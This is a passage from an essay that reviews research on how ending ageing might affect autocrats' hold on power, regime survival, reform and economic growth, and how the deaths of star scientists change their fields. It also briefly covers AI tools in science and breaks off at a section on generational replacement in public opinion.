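Bueno de Mesquita and Smith study the general's side of this. In their theory, a ruler stays in power by rewarding a group of essential supporters, the "winning coalition", of size *W*. He draws them from a larger pool of size *S*. A supporter who helps a challenger into power may find that the new ruler soon replaces him, so his chance of keeping his place is only *W/S*. If he stays loyal to an established ruler he keeps his place as long as that ruler lives. Let *h* be the chance that the ruler survives the next period. Loyalty then improves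 the supporter's chance of keeping his place by:

h × (1 − W/S)

With 100 supporters drawn from a pool of 1,000, loyalty to a healthy ruler (*h* = 1) is worth an extra 90 percentage points. If the ruler has an even chance of dying, the extra falls to 45. This is one reason rulers hide their illnesses.

To test the theory, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith used obituaries to find out what had killed leaders who died within ten years of leaving office. In the year before they died of a chronic illness such as cancer, leaders were nearly four times as likely as healthy ones to lose power to domestic opponents. The figure was about 2.5 times for deaths from other natural causes, which supporters would have found harder to foresee. Chronically ill leaders didn't seem to fall because they governed badly, since economic growth was, if anything, higher as they approached death. The researchers inferred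 health from the date of death, which is a weakness because losing power may itself shorten a life. Still, the Shah of Iran in 1979 and Ferdinand Marcos in 1986 fit the theory well, since both were seriously ill and their supporters did little to stop the crowds.

Supporters would rarely have this reason to desert an ageless ruler. He would benefit mostly at ages that now count as old. A healthy 50-year-old man is already almost certain to survive the next year, so his supporters have little reason to fear that he will die soon, and a treatment for ageing could hardly make them more loyal.

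Magni Berton and Panel argue that people who can't vote out a ruler may either revolt or wait for him to die, and that waiting is more attractive when he is old. In a working paper, they examined 171 outbreaks of civil conflict over control of government between 1946 and 2001. In autocracies with no junta, single party or royal family to manage the succession, which they call weakly institutionalised, the odds of an outbreak were about 5% lower for each extra year of the ruler's age, even after they allowed for his time in office. They found no such effect in democracies, military regimes or single-party states. In monarchies the risk seemed to rise with age, but that result is based on six conflicts.

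The published version, *Alternation through Death* (Magni Berton and Panel, 2018), found the same pattern for autocracies in general, using data on 160 countries from 1960 to 2008. It also gives Venice as an example. The doge was elected for life, but at an average age of 68, while most European kings of the period took the throne at about 33. Venice had few coups in several centuries.

If rebels are waiting for rulers to die, an ageless ruler should face more revolts. In the weakly institutionalised autocracies, where rulers averaged 59, conflicts broke out in about 3% of years. If an ageless ruler were as likely to face a revolt as a 30-year-old, the paper's estimates imply that conflicts would break out in between 7% and 14% of years. This is a large extrapolation, and a ruler may well survive a civil war.

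People inside the regime may also be counting on the ruler's death. Sandberg thought that a dictator's lieutenants might get fed up with waiting, and they would have more reason to if he never aged. According to Magni Berton and Panel's *Gerontocracy in a comparative perspective* (2021), autocratic elites tend to choose ageing leaders because they won't last long. Without ageing, elites would lose that safeguard, so they might either refuse to give anyone so much power or turn on the leader sooner.

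Supporters' loyalty would therefore tend to lengthen an ageless ruler's term and rebels' impatience would tend to shorten it, though loyalty probably has the larger effect. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith estimate that being ten years older raises a leader's risk of removal by coup, revolt or other irregular means by about 60%. That figure already accounts for any benefit an older leader gets from rebels who prefer to wait. If the same pattern held for rulers who never grew old, they would be safer on balance. But the estimate compares old rulers with younger ones who will also die, and nobody knows how people would treat a ruler they expected to outlive their grandchildren.

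The ruler himself might govern differently if he didn't age. *No Country for Old Men*, a study of dictators in 116 countries, found that economic growth falls as a dictator's time horizon shortens, so an ageless dictator might look after the economy better, and growth makes removal less likely. But Bueno de Mesquita and Smith found that growth rises as a sick leader nears death, so it's hard to know how much weight to give the first finding.

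### Autocrats are already getting older

Medicine has already lengthened rulers' lives somewhat. Jacob Nyrup, a political scientist at the University of Oslo, reports in a conference abstract that the average age of dictators has risen from 55 to 65 since 1950, while that of democratic leaders has stayed at around 55. In *The Case Against Eternal Life*, Nyrup tested three explanations for the rise: medical advances keep dictators alive longer, dictators have become better at keeping power, and they are older when they take over. The evidence favoured the first two. He attributes the steady age of democratic leaders to institutions that replace them regularly.

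Other figures are broadly consistent with Nyrup's. Stockemer and Kolodziejczyk (2025), in *The Age of World Leaders*, put the average age of presidents and prime ministers in the 2020s at slightly above 60, about what combining Nyrup's two groups would give. Magni Berton and Panel's average for democratic leaders between 1946 and 2001 was nearer 59 than 55, so the exact gap depends on how leaders and democracies are defined. *When Dictators Die* (2016) counted 55 dictators worldwide, eleven of them aged 69 or over.

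Nyrup's second explanation matters most for Sandberg's estimate. The estimate of four extra years assumes that rivals remain as dangerous as they were in his data. If autocrats have become better at staying in power, more of them now last until ageing removes them, so ending ageing would add more years to their rule. If the yearly risk of losing power from causes other than ageing halved, from 1/16 to 1/32, ageing autocrats would average 19 years in power and ageless ones 32. Ending ageing would then add about 13 years instead of 4.

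## Measuring what a ruler's death changes

Longer terms would matter little if a ruler's death changed only who held office. Any other effects are hard to measure because voters, generals or crowds tend to remove rulers when the economy is failing or the regime is already weak. A recovery afterwards may have nothing to do with the new leader.

Deaths from illness or accident avoid much of this problem. A heart attack is about as likely in a boom as in a slump, so the timing of the change in leader is close to random, much as if an experimenter had drawn lots to set the date. Economists call this a natural experiment.

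### Growth after 57 deaths

Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, listed 1,108 national leaders in 130 countries between 1945 and 2000, of whom 105 died in office. They excluded the 28 who were assassinated, since assassins may be responding to events in the country. The other 77 died of natural causes or in accidents. Heart disease was the most common cause. The accidents included an Australian prime minister's drowning while skin-diving and a Sri Lankan prime minister's fatal fall from a horse. Jones and Olken had enough data to study economic growth around 57 of these deaths.

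For each death they compared average yearly growth in income per person over the five years before with the five years after, ignoring the year of the death itself. Growth jumps about in every country, so they also had to work out how large a change to expect by chance. If a country's yearly growth has a standard deviation of σ, the difference between two five-year averages has a variance of 2σ²/5. They divided each squared change by this amount and took the average across all the deaths:

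J = average of (growth after − growth before)² / (2σ²/5)

J should be about 1 if leaders make no difference. It was 1.31, so the variance of these changes was 31% higher around deaths than normal. Chance alone would produce a figure that high about 6% of the time. The chance was about 2% in their second test, which ranked each change against other changes in the same country's history. When they pretended that each death had happened five or six years earlier, the effect disappeared, as it should.

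The extra variance gives an estimate of how much leaders matter. Yearly growth in these countries had a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points, so the effect of a leader one standard deviation better than average is:

√(0.31 × 6² / 5) ≈ 1.5 percentage points of growth a year

Over ten years, that would leave incomes about 16% higher. This estimate assumes that successors resemble their predecessors no more than any other leader would. If parties and families tend to pick similar people, the true effect is larger.

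Nearly all of the effect came from autocracies. For the 29 autocrats, J was 1.62, which implies an effect of 2.1 points a year. For the 22 democratic leaders, it was 1.00. Among the autocrats, growth changed sharply after the deaths of nine who ruled without political parties, but Jones and Olken found no clear change after the deaths of 15 who ruled with them. The groups are small, but the results fit the idea that a death matters most where one person had been making the decisions.

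Growth was as likely to get worse as to get better. Across all 57 deaths, it fell by a negligible 0.1 points on average. It rose by an average of 0.4 points after an autocrat died and fell by 0.5 after a democratic leader died, but that difference could easily be due to chance. An earlier draft, Jones and Olken (2004), reported that growth appeared to improve when autocrats died, but by 2005 the two economists described only a slight tendency in that direction.

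In the best-known cases, economic growth rose after the ruler died. China's economy grew by 1.7% a year under Mao and 5.9% a year after he died. In Mozambique, Samora Machel nationalised all private land and fought an insurgency, and the economy shrank by 7.7% a year until he died in a plane crash in 1986. His successor made peace and introduced free markets and multi-party elections, and growth has since averaged 2.4% a year.

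*Leader Value Added* (Easterly and Pennings, 2020) tested how well growth figures measure a leader's effect on growth, using a method that other economists had developed to judge schoolteachers by their pupils' test scores. Of 650 leaders who had served at least three years, only about 45 had an effect that the method could distinguish from zero. Average growth during a leader's term was a worse guide to that leader's effect than assuming that no leader had any. The paper's best estimates attributed to each leader about a sixth of the difference between growth during their term and normal growth, so a ruler whose country grew three percentage points faster than normal would get credit for half a point.

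Easterly and Pennings don't dispute that leaders matter in general, and they build on Jones and Olken's estimate of how much leaders vary. But their results mean that the Chinese and Mozambican figures prove little on their own. The leader with the largest clear benefit was Seretse Khama of Botswana, who died of stomach cancer in office in 1980. Longer lives would also keep rulers like him in power.

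It isn't clear how leaders change growth. Jones and Olken found that inflation shifted after autocrats died, but the evidence on government spending was mixed, and they found no clear change in trade or armed conflict. Because wars are rare, Jones and Olken could have missed an effect on conflict. Jones told Kellogg Insight (*Do Leaders Matter?*, 2007) that the effect on growth surprised him because he had expected leaders to affect only subtler policies.

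### How often the regime survives

Economic policy can change while the same group stays in charge. To find out whether a ruler's death also ends the regime, the political scientists Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Erica Frantz studied all 79 autocrats who died in office of natural causes between 1946 and 2012. *When Dictators Die* presents this research, and their Good Authority article *What happens when ailing dictators die?* summarises it.

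| | Ruler died in office | Ruler left some other way |
|---|---|---|
| Regime still in place the next year | 87% | 43% |
| Regime still in place five years later | 76% | 32% |
| Coup in the year the ruler left | 6% | 32% |
| Ruler's average time in power | 16 years | 7 years |

Even the few collapses rarely brought democracy. About ten of the 79 regimes had fallen by the following year, and new autocracies replaced about seven of them.

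Kendall-Taylor and Frantz explain this by the support a regime still has when its ruler dies naturally. A coup or revolt shows that powerful people or the public have turned against the regime, but a ruler who dies naturally leaves behind officials who had chosen to support him to the end. They could lose everything in a fight over the succession, so they usually unite behind a new leader. When Islam Karimov died in September 2016 after ruling Uzbekistan for 25 years, the constitution gave his powers to the chairman of the Senate, but the elite passed them smoothly to the prime minister, Shavkat Mirziyoyev. A strong party or army also helps manage the succession. The regime collapsed after only 6% of deaths in dictatorships that had one, compared with 22% in highly personal dictatorships, which had neither.

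The table makes a ruler's death look more harmless than it is. Coups and revolts are often attempts to destroy the regime, so regimes would do badly in the right-hand column whatever the effect of a natural death. Rulers who die in office have also usually outlasted their rivals and built a secure regime, as their 16 years in power suggest. A fairer test would compare the same regimes in years when the ruler died and years when the ruler did not.

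The figures allow a rough version of that test. By the year after the death, 13% of the regimes had fallen. Over the next four years, the share still in power dropped from 87% to 76%, a risk of about 3.3% a year, so the risk just after a death was about four times the later risk. Part of this gap exists because the weakest regimes fall first, but a ruler's death probably also raises the risk for even a secure regime for a short time.

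The long-run effect on regimes is still small. Suppose each of a regime's rulers died after 16 years in power, and each death added ten percentage points to the risk of collapse. That averages about 0.6 points a year on top of the usual annual risk of 3.3%. Without the added risk, the regime's expected life would rise from about 26 years to 30.

### When a death leads to reform

By this measure, Mao's death in 1976 changed nothing in China, because the Communist party stayed in power. Yet his chosen successor, Hua Guofeng, who had promised to uphold whatever Mao decided, soon lost control to Deng Xiaoping, who let farmers abandon Mao's collective farms. Bryan Caplan had such cases in mind when he argued in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008) that ideological change under communism came mostly from succession.

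The Soviet record supports him only in part. Repression eased under Khrushchev after Stalin died, but it tightened again under Brezhnev, who came to power by ousting Khrushchev rather than through a death. Three Soviet leaders then died within 28 months, between 1982 and 1985, before the party turned to Mikhail Gorbachev, who was 54. In North Korea, power has passed from father to son after two deaths, and the official creed has changed much less. A few communist successions can't show how often a death leads to reform.

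Assassination attempts provide many more cases, and whether one succeeds is largely luck. In November 1939, a bomb exploded in a Munich beer hall 13 minutes after Hitler had left. *Hit or Miss?* (Jones and Olken, 2007) compared attempts that killed a leader with attempts that failed, using about 300 attempts since 1875. A country was about 13 percentage points more likely to move to democracy after an autocrat's assassination than after a failed attempt, and the change tended to last.

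Failed assassinations may account for part of that gap, since a ruler who survives one may tighten his control. Assassins also often target rulers whose power is in dispute, whereas rulers who die of natural causes are usually secure. The result is good evidence that one person can hold back democracy, but it may overstate how much changes when an old and well-established ruler dies.

Political scientist Daniel Treisman found that rulers' natural deaths can lead to reform too, at least in richer countries. In Spain, his main example, income per person quadrupled under Franco between 1939 and 1975 without a comparable political opening, yet a few years after he died the country was near the top of international democracy ratings. *Income, Democracy, and Leader Turnover* (Treisman 2014) lists 21 dictators under whom income per person passed $6,000. In 16 cases, the country became more democratic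 in the decade after the dictator left. The average gain for all 21 was 8.1 points on a 21-point scale, compared with 1.1 for nondemocracies in general.

Some of these cases are weak evidence, because the long-serving leaders of Hungary, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria lost power in 1988 and 1989, as communism was collapsing across the region. Treisman therefore looked separately at 100 cases in which an autocrat died of natural causes. Ten years after the death, countries with incomes of $10,000 per person had gained nearly four points more than countries with incomes of $1,000. Income made no difference in decades when no leader left.

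His main explanation is that autocrats willing to reform soon either democratise or lose power, so those who remain for decades are mostly skilled opponents of reform. As their countries grow richer and better educated, pressure for change builds, but these rulers know how to resist it. A successor may be less determined or less able to do so. In a later review, Treisman (2020) found that the link between income and democracy temporarily grew stronger when many autocracies changed leaders, and that this happened during the first two waves of democratisation.

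Kendall-Taylor and Frantz's survival rates are compatible with Treisman's findings. They grouped rich and poor countries together and checked whether the regime had fallen one year or five years after a ruler's death, whereas Treisman looked at outcomes after ten years and took income into account. He writes that in poor countries one dictator usually replaces another.

Treisman also argues that economic growth helps an autocrat stay in office but creates a society that his heirs will struggle to control. An ageless ruler could benefit from growth while putting off succession indefinitely. If Treisman is right, life extension would block reform most in rich autocracies, where rulers could also most easily pay for it.

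This kind of reform can also follow when a ruler leaves office alive. Treisman's results were clearest for leaders who left peacefully through regular procedures, and next clearest for those who died naturally. A term limit that rulers obeyed might therefore work at least as well as death.

### Years in office and age

Life extension would give rulers more years in office but might spare them the effects of growing old, so it matters which of the two changes how they govern. Treisman's statistical model includes both time in office and age. In autocracies, each extra year in office lowered the odds of a move towards democracy by about 5%, of a move away from it by about 11%, and of a major change to the constitution by about 10%. The ruler's age had no detectable effect on any of the three. This weakens the case that younger brains would keep old rulers open to change.

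It is less clear whether individual rulers become more cautious or the more active ones simply lose power sooner. Treisman thinks the second explains much of the pattern. University graduates, who were more willing to reform in richer countries, made up 58% of autocrats in their first year but only 36% of those in their thirtieth. An ageless ruler might become ever more rigid if rulers grow more cautious over time, but would stay about as rigid as he was at the start if the pattern arises only because active rulers lose power sooner.

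Long rule also seems to make democracy less likely afterwards. In *After Putin*, Kendall-Taylor and Frantz (2022) studied autocrats in power since 1992, excluding monarchs. Democracy followed within a year for 24% of those who had ruled for at least 20 years, against 48% of those who had ruled for less. They argue that long-serving rulers weaken institutions and push aside competent officials, which leaves little for a democracy to build on. Among rulers of at least 20 years who were personalist, meaning they did not share power with a party or junta, the share was 20%. It was 8% for those who were also at least 65 when they left, though few rulers fit that description.

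Repression tends to rise towards the end of these long reigns. It rose most where the ruler went on to die in office. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz think this is because the elite agreed on using force to keep him in power. In the five years after a long-serving ruler left, repression usually eased, even though most of these countries remained autocracies. In Uzbekistan, for example, Mirziyoyev released some political prisoners, but constitutional changes in 2023 allowed him to stay in office until 2037.

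This seems to conflict with Treisman's finding that autocrats make fewer moves away from democracy as the years pass, but the two measures differ. Treisman's index tracks political rules, such as how open elections are. A ruler who has already closed elections has little room to tighten those rules further, but he can still arrest more people.

The evidence on growth is mixed. Papaioannou and van Zanden (2015), in *The Dictator Effect*, found that growth suffers the longer a dictator stays in power. *No Country for Old Men* attributed the harm to a dictator's time horizon shortening as he ages, which ending ageing ought to prevent. Jones and Olken found that neither a leader's age nor his years in office predicted whether growth would rise or fall after his death, though with only 57 deaths they might have missed a modest effect. Comparisons between long and short reigns may also understate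 the damage, because fast growth helps autocrats keep power, so those who last will include many who happened to rule in good years.

Less is known about whether rulers become more corrupt with time. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz report that personalist regimes are the most corrupt type of autocracy, but this compares kinds of regime, not a ruler's early and late years. They also argue that corrupt networks help autocracy outlast the ruler, because the people who profit from them keep outsiders from gaining influence.

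Aging may lead a ruler to allow some political opening before he dies. Tanaka (2018), in *Aging gracefully?*, found that between 1960 and 2012 autocrats became more likely, as they aged, to hold elections in which the opposition could legally compete. The effect was clear in personalist regimes but absent in one-party states, which usually have rules for the succession. Tanaka argues that an old ruler fears his supporters will desert him, and that an election can reassure them and give him a safer way out. About 66% of autocrats who held competitive elections avoided exile, prosecution and execution after leaving office, compared with 50% of those who held none.

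An ageless ruler would have less reason to take that risk. The loss to democracy might be small, since autocrats often hold elections they expect to win, and Treisman found no link between a ruler's age and moves towards democracy. But comparisons of a country before and after a ruler's death miss some of the effects of mortality if rulers and their supporters start preparing for it years in advance.

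## Measuring what a star scientist's death changes in the field

Max Planck, whose work began quantum physics, wrote that a new scientific truth gains acceptance because "its opponents eventually die, and a new generation grows up" already familiar with it, not because it persuades those opponents. This is often paraphrased as "science advances one funeral at a time." If Planck was right, scientists who lived for centuries might hold back their fields for just as long.

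Scientists' deaths offer the same kind of natural experiment as rulers' deaths, and economists have used them to study how a research field changes when its star dies. Unlike a ruler, a leading scientist has no army or party, and nothing formally stops a rival from publishing.

### 452 deaths in the life sciences

*Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) begins with 12,935 elite life scientists in the United States, about 5% of the profession. Each had unusually large grants, many citations or patents, membership of a national academy, or a major award early in their career. Of these, 452 died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research, at a median age of 61. About half died after a long illness and 41% suddenly.

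The economists then had to define each star's subfields without relying on who had worked with whom. They took papers from the star's last five years that listed the star as last author, the position biologists give the head of the laboratory. For each paper, an algorithm in PubMed, the US database of medical research, listed the papers closest to it in subject, and that list became a subfield. These subfields are narrow. For example, a 1998 paper by Ira Herskowitz on how yeast forms spores produced a list of just 72 papers.

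Subfields grow and decline even when no star dies, so comparing them only before and after a death would be misleading. For each dead star's paper, the economists found others from the same journal and year, with similar numbers of authors and citations, whose last author was a living star of about the same age. Herskowitz's yeast paper had ten such matches, including one on hepatitis C. In all, 3,076 subfields had lost a star and 31,142 had not. The economists measured the effect of a death as the change in the first group minus the change in the second. The two groups had followed similar trends until the deaths.

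After a star died, papers by former co-authors fell by 20.7%, while papers by everyone else rose by 8.6%. (The 2018 version of the working paper gives the same figure.) Since co-authors had written only about 11% of the papers, the overall change should be roughly:

0.89 × 8.6% − 0.11 × 20.7% ≈ 5.4%

The direct estimate was 5.2%, with a margin of error that just includes zero. Five years after the death, the outsiders' gain had fully offset the co-authors' decline.

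The increase was largest among papers that other scientists later cited heavily. The table covers papers by people who had never written with the star, ranked against all papers published in the same year.

| Citations the paper eventually received | Change after the star's death |
|---|---|
| Bottom quarter | −3% |
| Second quarter | +1% |
| Third quarter | +3% |
| Top 25%, excluding the top 5% | +13% |
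| Top 5%, excluding the top 1% | +26% |
| Top 1% | +38% |

Chance could easily explain the changes in the bottom three quarters, but not the others. Most of the growth came from people who had done little or no work in the subfield before, rather than from the star's established rivals. These newcomers worked on the subfield's central questions but brought in ideas from elsewhere. The number of papers citing nothing from within the subfield rose by about 14%, while the number citing work within it did not rise. The newcomers rarely overturned what the field already believed.

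The effect is small in absolute terms. People who had never worked with the star published about 3.3 papers a year in each subfield, so an 8.6% rise means one extra paper every three or four years.

### How a star keeps outsiders away

Few of the 452 stars held formal positions that would have let them block other people's grants or papers. In the five years before they died, only three sat on the panels that judge grant applications to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, and only three edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders choose not to compete with a dominant figure. Outsiders' papers rose by 13% after the death of a star in the more cited half of the group, and by a statistically doubtful 4% after the deaths of the other stars.

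A star's colleagues may also keep a field closed to outsiders after the star dies. After the deaths of more cited stars, outsiders' papers rose by 14% in subfields where few or none of the star's co-authors had recently sat on NIH panels, but showed no rise where more of them had. The rise also looked smaller in subfields whose members mostly cited and worked with one another. Many of these differences could be due to chance, and the subfields may have differed in other ways. Still, the pattern resembles what happens after a dictator dies, when a strong party helps the same group stay in charge.

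### What the field loses

In *Superstar Extinction*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2010) studied the co-authors of 112 star scientists who died unexpectedly early. The co-authors' quality-adjusted output fell by 5–8% and did not recover. The fall was steepest for those working on the same ideas as the star, which suggests that they had lost a source of ideas, not just a famous name on their papers.

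In *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation*, Jaravel, Petkova and Bell (2018) found a similar loss among ordinary inventors. They used US tax and patent records to follow people whose co-inventor had died young. Eight years later, the survivors' earnings were 4% lower than they otherwise would have been, and their citation-weighted patent output was 15% lower. Close teams suffered most because long-time collaborators are hard to replace, and longer lives would preserve such partnerships.

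A star's death probably does not increase the total amount of research, and the total number of papers may well fall. The newcomers did not publish more overall, because their extra papers replaced work they would have done on other subjects. The 5.2% increase also leaves out the star's own papers. An average star had about seven of these subfields, so the newcomers' gain comes to roughly two papers a year, whereas the star had averaged about four a year over a career.

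Any benefit comes from the change of direction. The largest increases came in subfields where the star's work had been losing momentum, and the newcomers' high citation counts suggest that other scientists found their ideas useful. In the working paper, Azoulay and colleagues concluded that stars hold on to their position "a bit too long" and suggested measures such as capping any one laboratory's funding. They dropped the conclusion and the proposals from the published version. They pointed out that a strong leader may help a young field by getting everyone to use the same methods.

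These results are hard to extend to ageless scientists. The study compares subfields that lost a leader at about 60 with subfields whose leaders were ageing too, most of whom would have retired within a decade or two. A field with the same leader for a hundred years might become steadily more stagnant. Or outsiders who no longer expected a vacancy might stop waiting and compete, as rebels might under an ageless ruler.

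The age pattern also fits poorly with Planck's claim, because most of the effect came from stars who died relatively young, while the deaths of older stars made little measurable difference. Perhaps older stars have already lost much of their influence. A treatment for ageing would let them keep it if they lose it because they tire, but would make little difference if they lose it because newer ideas overtake them.

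The results may not apply outside the life sciences. In fields that depend on very expensive equipment, such as particle physics, the insiders who control it are likely to take over when a leader dies. In mathematics, where people often work alone, newcomers may have less need to wait for a leader to die.

Newcomers who enter a field after a star's death are disproportionately likely to become stars. Azoulay told the American Economic Association that the people who are blocked today will later block others. If nobody aged, many of them would wait far longer to reach that position.

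### Who accepted Darwin, and when

Azoulay and his colleagues studied everyday research, but Planck was talking about scientific revolutions. *Planck's Principle* (Hull, Tessner and Diamond, 1978) tested his claim on British scientists' response to Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. It followed the written opinions of 78 scientists from 1859 to 1869, according to Hektoen International, a journal of medical humanities. Age explained less than a tenth of the variation in their acceptance of evolution. The few who still rejected it in 1869 were several years older on average than the converts, so Planck wasn't completely wrong. But many older scientists changed their minds within ten years rather than rejecting evolution until they died.

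Older geologists accepted plate tectonics, the theory that the continents sit on moving plates, sooner than younger ones did. One plausible reason is that geologists with secure posts risked less by backing an unorthodox theory than junior ones who still had to find jobs. In France, the first chemists to accept Lavoisier's theory of oxygen, between 1772 and 1777, were middle-aged men close to him. Younger chemists converted faster than older ones only after 1785, when the theory was already prevailing.

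The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier concludes from such cases that good arguments persuade most scientists quickly. He notes that plate tectonics went from speculation to textbook example in about a dozen years.

All these theories eventually had overwhelming evidence behind them, which makes them a favourable test for Mercier's view. Azoulay and his colleagues suggest that the consequences of resisting such theories are too serious, whereas a leader's preferences count for more in ordinary research, where the evidence is rarely decisive. Both sets of results can therefore be right. Ageless scientists would probably not have kept Darwin's theory from being accepted, but they might slow many smaller changes.

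### Ageing, experience and seniority

Older scientists might resist new ideas because their brains have aged, because they have spent decades on the old ones, or because senior posts reward them for defending their earlier work.

*Aging Scientists and Slowed Advance* (Cui, Wu and Evans, 2022) followed about 1.1 million researchers who had published for at least twenty years. The average age of the papers they cited rose from eight years at the start of a career to twelve after forty years. They also became more likely to criticise other people's papers, especially those by younger scientists. Fields with more long-serving scientists took up new topics more slowly. Fields usually aged before they slowed, but the study could not establish that ageing caused the slowdown.

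Even an extremely long career might not leave a scientist completely out of date. If the average age of a scientist's references kept rising by a month a year, someone 200 years into a career would cite papers about 25 years old on average. They would be well behind their colleagues but still reading work from the previous few decades. Nobody knows whether the trend would continue that long.

An enlarged team, including Yiling Lin, published a study of 12.5 million scientists in the journal *Science* in May 2026. Using years since first publication as its measure of age, it found that older scientists became better at combining existing ideas in new ways but produced less "disruptive" work. Disruption here has a technical meaning. Let *i* be the number of later papers that cite a paper but none of its sources, *j* the number that cite both, and *k* the number that cite only the sources. The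 score is:

D = (i − j) / (i + j + k)

A paper that makes its predecessors unnecessary scores close to 1, and a paper that people cite together with its predecessors scores below zero.

Researchers seriously dispute whether the disruption index measures innovation, as in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation* (2026). One problem is that reference lists have grown longer, so a paper that cites a work is now more likely to cite the work's sources too. That lowers the work's score even if it is just as original. Scientists' later papers could therefore score worse simply because they appeared in later decades. A re-analysis with alternative measures in *Generalization and the Rise of System-level Creativity in Science* (2025) still found declines with career age, but they were sharpest in the measures closest to disruption. The decline is probably real but smaller than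 the disruption scores suggest.

Packalen and Bhattacharya provide evidence that doesn't depend on the disputed score. They searched biomedical papers for newly coined terms and compared the use of those terms with how long the researchers had been publishing. According to Diverse: Issues In Higher Education, papers by early-career scientists were more likely to try out newer ideas. Papers with a young first author and an experienced last author were the most likely to do so, so older scientists do not necessarily hold younger ones back.

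Biological ageing is unlikely to be the main cause. The mental abilities that researchers need decline significantly only from about 80, according to *The combined effects of age and seniority on research performance* (2018), and most researchers have retired by then. Scientists' references start getting older in the first years of their careers, when most are around 30. A treatment that kept scientists' brains young would therefore leave most of the problem in place.

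Experience and seniority are harder to separate, because they usually increase together. Pittwire (2026), the University of Pittsburgh's news service, reports that the paper a scientist cites most over a career typically came out about two years before the scientist's first publication. This suggests that early training has a lasting effect. But scientists whose greatest success came early shifted towards older references faster than those who succeeded late, which suggests that reputation matters too. In an interview with Steimer (2026) for *New research shows scientific innovation narrows as scientists age*, James Evans, who co-wrote the study, compared them to ageing musicians whose fans want only the old hits.

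Senior scientists also spread old ideas to others. The team compared preprints with their published versions and found that older peer reviewers pushed authors to cite older work. Laboratory heads had a similar effect on their younger colleagues. A professor who did not age could influence many generations of students in this way.

Generalists, who keep changing fields, seem to avoid much of the decline in disruptiveness. In *The Longevity of Innovation*, Lin, Risha and colleagues (2026) measured how readily a scientist enters new fields as β in the formula F ~ N^β, where *F* is the number of fields the scientist has worked in and *N* is the number of papers. The economist and psychologist Herbert Simon had a β of 0.72, so each doubling of his papers took him into about 65% more fields. For the physicist Giovanni Abbiendi, with a β of 0.23, the increase was 17%. Among 87,419 people with careers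 of at least forty years, generalists, like specialists, became less disruptive with time, but late in their careers they were still about as disruptive as specialists at the start of theirs.

If changing fields helps scientists stay original, longer lives could help too, since someone with 200 working years could start again in a new subject several times. But unusually curious people may be more likely both to change fields and to stay original, in which case pushing other scientists to move would achieve less. Incentives also favour staying in one field, because generalists publish fewer papers. Lin and colleagues found that the share of generalists among new scientists had fallen in all ten disciplines they examined.

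### When US professors no longer had to retire

The United States has already let academic careers run longer. Congress banned mandatory retirement for most workers in 1986 but let universities keep a retirement age of 70 for tenured professors until the end of 1993. Using records from about a hundred colleges and universities, Ashenfelter and Card (2002) found in *Did the Elimination of Mandatory Retirement Affect Faculty Retirement?* that after that exemption ended, retirement rates at 70 and 71 fell from very high levels to about the rate for 69-year-olds.

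The effect on hiring follows from simple arithmetic. If the number of posts is fixed, then:

new hires per year = number of posts / average years in a post

A department with 30 posts and 30-year careers hires one person a year. If careers last 36 years, it hires five people every six years. If they last 300 years, it hires one person a decade. Larson and Gomez Diaz (2012) applied this reasoning to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in *Nonfixed Retirement Age for University Professors* and estimated that ending mandatory retirement had cut openings for new professors by about a fifth.

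The scientific workforce got older, but the change in the law was not the main reason. Between 1993 and 2019, the share of US scientists and engineers with doctorates who were aged 55 to 75 grew, and within that group the share over 65 more than doubled to 27%, according to Clancy's *age and the impact of innovations*. Most of the ageing up to 2008 came from the large baby-boom generation, and later retirement added to it. The 2026 *Science* study found that American science aged faster after 1994.

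Young scientists were waiting longer for independence even before the law changed. *The effects of aging of scientists on their publication and citation patterns* (2008) reports that the average age at which researchers with PhDs received their first major NIH grant rose from 34.3 in 1970 to 41.7 in 2004. Longer training and tougher competition for money probably account for much of this increase.

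Ending mandatory retirement was only a mild test of life extension, because it added just a few years to some careers and the professors still aged, but it noticeably reduced openings. Universities could avoid this by creating more posts, but if careers became much longer, they would have to keep expanding to hire young people at the old rate. They could also put professors on fixed terms. Slowing ageing without either change would make academic jobs much scarcer for newcomers, whatever it did for older scientists' minds.

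### Whether AI opens fields or narrows them

AI tools could weaken the hold of senior scientists by letting newcomers do work that once needed a large laboratory. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, looked for signs of this in 41.3 million natural-science papers published between 1980 and 2025. They trained a language model to pick out the papers that used AI and found about 311,000.

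Junior scientists who used AI took an average of 7.33 years to lead their first project, compared with 8.70 years for those who did not. They were also less likely to leave research. But teams that used AI had fewer junior members, averaging 1.99 compared with 2.89 on other teams. The difference was smaller for established scientists, who averaged 3.58 on teams that used AI and 4.01 on those that did not. AI may therefore help the young scientists who get a place on a team while leaving fewer places for others to train. The comparison cannot prove that AI caused either difference, since ambitious scientists may be quicker to adopt new tools.

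The AI papers also covered a narrower range of subjects. Hao and colleagues used another language model to map the papers, placing those on similar subjects close together. On this map, samples of AI papers spread 4.63% less widely than equal-sized samples of other papers. Papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22% less likely to cite one another, which suggests that many people were working separately on the same popular problem. The researchers think scientists are drawn to subjects with plenty of data because AI works best there.

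AI papers were less than 1% of the total, so they can't have narrowed science as a whole by close to 4.63%. The effect could grow as more scientists use AI. But most of the data cover earlier tools that sorted images or found patterns in measurements, and are a poor guide to AI agents that choose and carry out research themselves. Such agents might make it much easier to enter an unfamiliar field, as the newcomers did after a star's death. They might also direct everyone to the same problems, and a field could then stagnate even if new people kept arriving.

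## Separating changed minds from changed generations

Moral and political change may depend more on older generations dying than scientific change does, because scientists can settle many disputes with evidence, while voters have less evidence to help them decide whether something is right.

*The Cohort as a Concept in the Study of Social Change* (Ryder 1985, first published in 1965) makes the classic argument that a society can change even as its members become set in their ways, because a new birth cohort arrives every year as members of the old ones die. Norman Ryder, a demographer, called this "demographic metabolism". It means that a country's opinion can reverse even if nobody changes their mind. Each new cohort threatens stability, since its members have to learn all of society's rules from nothing, but it also gives the society a chance to change.

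Public opinion can shift without anyone changing their mind, because younger generations replace older ones. Many discussions of public opinion leave this out. Firebaugh showed how to measure it in *Where does social change come from?*, using surveys that ask a new sample of people the same question each time.

### The arithmetic of replacement

The method fits a straight-line equation to the answers:

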